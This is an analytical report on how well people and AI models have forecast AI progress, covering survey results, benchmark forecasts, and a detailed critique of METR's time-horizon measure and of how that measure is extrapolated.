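In biology, forecasters expected too little of AI on a written test and too much of beginners who used it in a laboratory. Matching virologists on a test depends only on the model, while success in the laboratory also depends on whether beginners ask the right questions, understand the answers and have steady enough hands to carry them out. Persuasion also depends on how another person responds, so forecasters' tendency to underestimate benchmark scores is not a good reason to raise forecasts of how persuasive AI will be.

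## One-year forecasts by contest entrants and individual researchers

The experts and superforecasters on the panels mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. People who enter contests about AI progress tend to follow the field closely and expect it to move fast, and their median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were much closer. They still underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

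### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, asked its readers in the winter of 2024–25 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 entrants, many of whom heard about the survey on X or through AI Digest's newsletter.

The entrants were mostly junior and unusually worried about AI. Epoch AI reported that 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

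| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (problems from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
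| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, a model scores 0 for matching the performance of its starting code, 1 for matching an expert's reference solution, and above 1 for beating that solution. The 1.13 result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher.

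The combined FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because the errors of two groups of entrants happened to cancel. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. About a third of the entrants had already answered, and their median was roughly 30 points too low. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. A handful of people answered the same question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, and their forecast of 65.7% was further off than the combined one.

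### Why some of the forecasts missed

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some entrants did not extend the trend and wrote only that the problems looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The survey also gave all entrants an outdated starting point, listing 35% as the best score. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

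SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Entrants argued that companies tune their models for this test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Both arguments were sensible, but some entrants started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which had five attempts at each problem, while the survey's rules allowed one. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also overestimated scores on this benchmark. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, and the actual figure was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

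The cautious entrants thought OSWorld would require a model to interpret screenshots well, which was difficult for language models. Much of the test did not require this, and by the end of the year the best AI system had matched the 72.4% that computer-science students had scored. Scores from before and after July 2025 are only roughly comparable, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks that month.

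Part of the error on revenue also came from an outdated starting value. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue times 12, and the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated value therefore accounts for around 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual revenue. The rest is a forecasting error, because many entrants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew by a factor of 4.8.

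### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in each of four areas.

| Area | Change in the question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
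| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None | – |

The average penalty on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons question, which the organisers could easily have left out. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous. It counted as a yes in the final scoring because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard for "high". Without that question, the average would be 0.14.

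A model could meet that standard either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training. Many entrants doubted that models would do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted the second, but were wrong about that. However, a risk rating reflects a company's view of its own test results, and in the Active Site trial, beginners with AI completed all three main laboratory tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

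OpenAI's new framework had no category for persuasion, so the survey's only question about persuasion never got an answer.

### Short and long timelines

Entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster progress on the benchmarks than the others did, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the five benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and chance could easily explain it.

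The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, pointed out in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the entrants had been about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030. It wrote that, naively, this suggests the world is on track for 2030. But the entrants with later dates did just as well on the same questions, so the results give little reason to prefer 2030 over a later date. Two people can also agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful.

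AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on January 25, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, have been betting on some of the same questions. In April, traders on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a score between 170 and 175 a 28% chance, and one between 175 and 180 a 26% chance. The record in November was 174. In March, traders on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be below four months.

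### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss record, came third in the 2025 survey. But she overestimated scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3's result, and she expected revenue of only about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in which she underestimated how fast AI would improve at programming.

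Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026 was 24 hours of skilled human work. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because of signs that progress had sped up. She put the chance of a time horizon above roughly 40 hours at 20%.

Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that the best models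 would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

Cotra also questioned whether the length of a task would remain a good guide to its difficulty. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, but a project of several months usually can be divided and may be little more than a bundle of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. She thought this probably would not work completely, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

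Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also too low. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year. It had reached 174 by November, although Epoch AI changed its method that month. She expected a score of about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which AI has almost certainly passed since.

Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten tasks by the end of the year. She gave each of the five easier tasks about an 80% chance and each of the five harder ones about 20%. In August she reviewed all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

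| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film with two characters | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
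| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

AI did much better at mathematics than she had forecast. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open research questions. When she wrote that AI had beaten her prediction about journal papers, several people objected that it could not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. She concluded that the prediction had been "beaten in spirit".

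The prediction that AI could not plan a wedding from start to finish was "very clearly far from falsified". Cotra was sure she would have heard of the first such wedding, because plenty of people would pay for the service. She expected poor reliability and judgement to cause serious problems in a project of that size. It was unclear whether AI could plan even a birthday party. Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring. One model's assessment was that AI had probably already planned one without anyone documenting it. The other's was that AI could not do it yet, and she leaned towards that view.

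This unevenness fits Steinhardt's expectation that models would learn long tasks in one field after another. Software agents were handling day-long tasks by the spring. Kokotajlo's view would have suggested that what they had learned would carry over to arranging caterers and seating plans, but by August it had not.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The ten tasks support that only loosely. Her probabilities imply five successes by December 31 (four easier tasks and one harder one), so at an even rate there should have been three with 60% of the forecast period over. There were three, or four if the mathematics paper counts. She also noted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

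### How selection produces opposite verdicts

In a yearly audit on LessWrong, a web forum where many people discuss AI, jessicata collects notable predictions about AI and checks them once their dates have passed. Eight of the 11 predictions about 2025 expected too much of AI, and one expected too little. Someone who read only Cotra's posts from 2026 might conclude the opposite, that informed people underestimate AI.

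One of the eight gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but not until November 2026 and with another company's model. Another said that an agent called Manus could replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The audit also marked as false Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Readers argued about that verdict because Amodei had not specified whose code he meant or how to count it.

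According to the audit, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Suppose half of all forecasts are too high and half too low, but forecasts of fast progress are three times as likely to attract attention. Three-quarters of the forecasts people remember will then be too high, even though forecasters as a whole have no bias. In the audit, 8 of 11 forecasts (73%) were too high.

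AI Digest avoided this problem by asking all entrants the same questions and counting every answer. But they were volunteers with unusually short timelines, so their results don't show how well AI researchers in general can forecast.

Scoring forecasts early creates the opposite bias, as it did for LEAP, because only forecasts that were too low can be proven wrong before the deadline. Cotra's March post was about the one forecast that was already clearly too low. In August she scored all ten tasks, including those AI had not managed, and the results were more mixed.

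Another difficulty is that some forecasters choose their own questions and grade their own answers. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has made about ten predictions a year since 2018. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reports that of the 69 it has graded, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Only two of the latest ten were fully right. Many of the predictions concern business or politics, and none gives a probability, so readers can't check their calibration. The success rate also depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

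The grading can be generous too. In 2021 the report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy on a standard test (90.88%) with a tenth of the parameters. The model it counted as a success reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters.

### Overconfidence in both camps

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, posed 30 questions to his readers about 2027 and 2030. For most quantities, he asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. The first deadline has not passed, but he could already show that many of the ranges were too narrow.

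One question in Carlini (2025) asked readers what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Readers who were unsure could answer "0% to 100%", but most gave narrow ranges. These ranges differed so much that no possible result falls inside more than half of them, so at most half of these readers can be right, when about 90% should be. Some readers expected AI to beat less than half the field even in the best case, though OpenAI's o1 could probably already do better than that. Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it would never be useful.

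AI Digest's entrants did much better on this measure. They could add ranges that they were 80% sure of. For most of the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did. AI Digest asked about one year ahead and gave past scores for each question, which could explain the difference between the two surveys. Also, only about a third of its entrants gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

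### AI models as forecasters of AI progress

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six frontier models forecast scientific advances. The benchmark, CUSP, contains 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. The main results cover those that came after a model's training data ended. The questions about each advance can cover whether it will happen, which technical approach will work, how the model would solve the problem itself, and when the result will appear.

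The models were good at picking the approach that worked, with GPT-5.4 choosing correctly from four options 79% of the time. But no model got more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, which is below the 57% that answering "no" every time would have scored. The yes-or-no questions are hard because the false claims are altered versions of true ones. A model may correctly predict where a field is heading and still fail to tell which of two similar results researchers will find.

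The models predicted dates more accurately in AI than in other sciences. A forecast of the exact month scored 1, and each month of error reduced the score by about 10%. The models averaged 0.48 in AI, which is the score for a date about seven months off, and between 0.20 and 0.29 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine.

Every model tended to give dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was six and a half months for GPT-5.4. Part of this error comes from how CUSP chooses its events. Suppose 100 possible advances each have an even chance of arriving by March 2026, and a forecaster gives March 2026 as the median estimate for each. That forecast is sound for the whole group, but CUSP includes only the 50 or so advances that arrived by then, so the forecaster's dates will look too late.

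CUSP also includes questions about events that have not yet happened, which avoid this problem. In one, the models were told that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was 79.6% in April 2026, and had to predict when it would pass 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction, though this is only one question.

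Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. People were also better at estimating dates. But many of the advances were already public when people answered, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, so the comparison is little evidence of how people would do against the best current models.

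Training a model for a narrower forecasting task seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark matched or beat frontier models. The ideas all came from research on language processing, and the team has not yet tested whether the predictions help anyone choose what to work on.

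## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours and the LEAP panel's forecast of 3.4 hours both refer to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters use it more than any other measure as evidence that the next models will handle longer work. The time horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. Other people's re-analyses of the data have broadly supported the growth rate. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and they describe well-specified technical tasks, which are only part of what people mean by planning.

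### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program or rule that scores the result. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Getting a tool that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes about eight hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

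METR timed skilled people on these tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and most earned bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR had no usable time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each. For the research problems from RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score people had reached after seven to nine hours.

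AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, with software that let them run commands and see the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*. It has the same shape as the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Software finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%.

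A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models. METR also tries to count only work that can't easily be divided, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. Debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

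### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two values imply a *β* of about 1, so the odds of success are about *h*/*t*. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. For a 99% success rate, the odds are 99 to 1, and the task would have to take a person only about 36 seconds.

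The curve falls this slowly because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The chance that such a model will complete a two-hour job therefore depends heavily on the kind of job.

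METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 80% horizon can also mislead. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note that the curve used to estimate it has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves only on the hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at any task. The 2025 paper found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, but this close match is weak confirmation of the trend because both horizons come from the same curve.

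### The argument that errors compound

A well-known argument held that long tasks would stay out of reach however good each step became. If a model gets each step right with probability *r*, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of completing *n* steps is *r*^*n*. With 99% reliability per step, half of attempts fail by about step 69. With 99.9%, half fail by about step 693, and fewer than 1% complete 5,000 steps.

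Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in talks in 2023. He argued that if each token has some chance of taking an answer off course, the chance that the answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length. He thought only a major redesign of language models could fix this.

By the same arithmetic, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long, which is a reason for optimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would achieve this, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. For the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate per step would only need to halve in that time.

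The weakest assumption is that every mistake is permanent. A programmer who breaks something usually finds out when a test fails, and so does an AI agent. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and half of its attempts will get through 693 steps without such damage instead of 69.

Kwa and colleagues found signs that models were getting better at changing course when an action did not work. They read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that did not work, and o1 only twice. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 succeeded at the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

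If agents failed at a constant rate as they worked, their success would fall exponentially with the length of the task. For a model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts different results from METR's curve:

| Success rate | Task length on METR's curve (*β* = 1) | Task length with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
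| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 20% | 3.9 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 10% | 8.9 hours | 3.3 hours |

The two curves are close for short tasks but diverge for long ones, where a model that sometimes recovers from its errors should do better than the constant rate predicts. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the curves on a collection of mathematical programming problems and found that both gave similar model rankings and horizons. The paper warns that METR's curve is a convenient summary of success rates and does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down.

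Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence of whether failures are random slips. If they were, a model would often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. They calculated that the figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the particular task, and many failures probably come from something the model cannot do however often it tries, which more reliable steps alone would not fix.

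### Tests of long execution and planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution separately by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models repeatedly looked up numbers in a list and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own earlier mistakes.

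LeCun's argument assumed a constant error rate, which was too optimistic for those models. Making the models larger did not stop the error rate from rising, but letting them reason before answering largely did. A forecaster in 2023 who relied only on scale would have missed this improvement, because it came from changes in training and in how models use computation when answering.

In planning tests, the model has to find the steps itself. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested an early version of o1 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time. The model solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles, but only 52.8% of those that used unrelated words for the blocks and moves. It solved about 24% of larger puzzles, which needed at least 20 moves. The model is now two years old, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. The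 test is still useful for separating the ability to make a plan from the ability to follow one, since a model could follow a 1,000-step recipe perfectly and be unable to write a 20-step one.

### From seven months to 3.6 months

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days). Models from 2024 alone suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

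METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and re-tested 14 models. The table gives the doubling times on the old and new task sets.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row match partly because METR did not re-test the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in both columns. In the second row, growth is faster on the new tasks because those tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are a better set but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the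 faster growth since 2023 comes from the choice of tasks. Growth since 2024 is still faster than the long-run trend on either set.

The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to the speed-up in this and other measures. The post *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the January figures as growth of about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times at the old pace. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and companies can no longer scale up that training so quickly.

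By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results on a new set of tasks that would take people far longer. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, states that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months on the new tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

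The predicted slowdown had therefore not clearly begun by November. The new doubling time is about three weeks longer than the 89 days that METR measured for models since 2024, but the tasks had changed again, so the difference is not evidence of slowing.

### What an extrapolation gives

If the horizon is *h*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, it will be *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. The table starts from five hours, roughly the record at the end of 2025, and shows how much the forecast depends on *d*. A working month is 167 hours.

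| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | 35 months |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 508 hours | 18 months |

A task length of one working week in November 2026 fits the four-month row well and is more than twice what the seven-month trend predicted. It is above Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours and below her March guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

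This is still a weaker test of the faster trend than it appears. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the five-hour record, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If its true horizon was at the top of that range, about 12 hours, growth to 40 hours in a year matches a seven-month doubling time. The two horizons were also estimated on different sets of tasks.

An error in the growth rate throws a forecast off more the further ahead it looks, while a constant error in the level shifts every predicted date by the same amount. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting for this would delay each predicted date by 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the old pace and 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours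 in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would reach that horizon in the middle of 2027.

The method doesn't guarantee that growth will stay exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. They fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR had compared an exponential with a straight line and with a curve that shoots towards infinity, and the exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better. METR did not use a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing and because where such a curve would flatten depends on tiny differences in the early data. Those are sensible reasons for METR to draw an exponential, but they don't help a forecaster estimate how likely the trend is to bend next year.

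### How good the human times are

Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Across all 228 tasks, 29% of the lengths came from an expert's judgement, according to Nguyen and Fithian. A 12-hour horizon therefore depends mostly on tasks with estimated lengths.

Because there are so few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis also have large effects. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

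METR's main reply to the concern about uncertain levels is that all models share the errors. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, and the slope of the line hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this in late November by treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

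METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test for another bias, which might also change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the newest models, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate.

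People's failures also raise the question of whether a 50% success rate is a fair standard for models. Of roughly 460 human attempts at one large group of tasks, METR counted 286 successes after removing failures and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that requiring the same success rate at every length understates progress towards human level, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. It compares models with people's success rates and estimates that AI would match people on METR's tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 against a stronger group. It also acknowledges that the horizons depend heavily on which people METR tests.

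### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and allowed the relation between difficulty and human time to be curved, whereas METR's formula requires a straight line.

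The relation is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task in METR's set is barely harder for a model than a two-minute one, so the first of those two jumps is much easier than the second. The new curve predicted success on tasks not used to fit it better than the straight line did on all 12 measures the two statisticians used, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. It mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now old. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

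Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score based on its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the horizons from the standard method, more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's line may therefore track the models' relative ability well, even where the hours are misleading. But nobody knows whether the relation between ability and hours stays straight for month-long tasks. Horizons could shoot up with little real improvement if the relation has another flat stretch there, or stall while models keep getting better if it has a steep one.

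*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, objects more generally that nobody can establish whether AI capability is "improving exponentially". One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but AI capability has no such unit. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a good example of the problem.

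The objection matters less for narrower forecasts. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a day's programming can use a prediction in hours even if a 16-hour horizon doesn't represent twice the ability of an 8-hour one. The tasks used to measure the horizon only have to resemble the employer's work.

### Whether the tasks resemble training

AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models on the kind of verifiable work that METR tests. The trend could therefore reflect how much companies have trained models for such tasks more than how well models handle long work in general. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models cannot memorise the answers, but companies can still train on thousands of similar problems.

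METR has also estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth, from very different starting levels. A critic of METR's chart, replying to readers at the online publication Transformer, did not accept this as independent support. The critic argued that many of the human times in those other tests are guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that companies train heavily for all of them. If the critic is right, the trends in different fields could share one cause.

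The best check would be tasks that companies have not trained for or cannot easily train for. Data on real work inside AI companies offer one comparison. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these data imply far shorter horizons than extending METR's trend does. METR's November update offers a second comparison.

### Tests of judgment without fast feedback

For that update, METR added tasks that matter for AI research but have no quick, automatic test of success. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

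Reinforcement learning should help least with this kind of work, because a researcher who picks a poor question may not find out for a year. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of rapid AI progress, welcomed METR's move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short. He said researchers still need to do much more of this testing.

METR's staff are specialists judging proposals for their own field, so a design that fails to impress them might still be as good as what most programmers would produce. The two tests do show that models able to finish a week of checkable work can still fail at a task that experienced researchers do as part of their job. But two tests are not enough to show how quickly that gap is closing. A forecaster would need results from the same tests on several generations of models.

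### Finishing a long task and planning in an open situation

METR's tasks cover only part of what Shevlane and colleagues meant by long-horizon planning, which includes coping with surprises in unfamiliar settings. An agent that spends the equivalent of a week on a program has to decide what order to work in, remember what it has tried and change course when something fails. But METR supplies the goal, the starting files and a clear standard of success, and the agent can usually test a half-finished solution as often as its budget allows.

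A model could have a time horizon of several hundred hours and still plan a product launch badly. The planner has to decide what success means before starting. Suppliers and competitors react to each move, some choices cannot be undone, and the first clear feedback may come months later.

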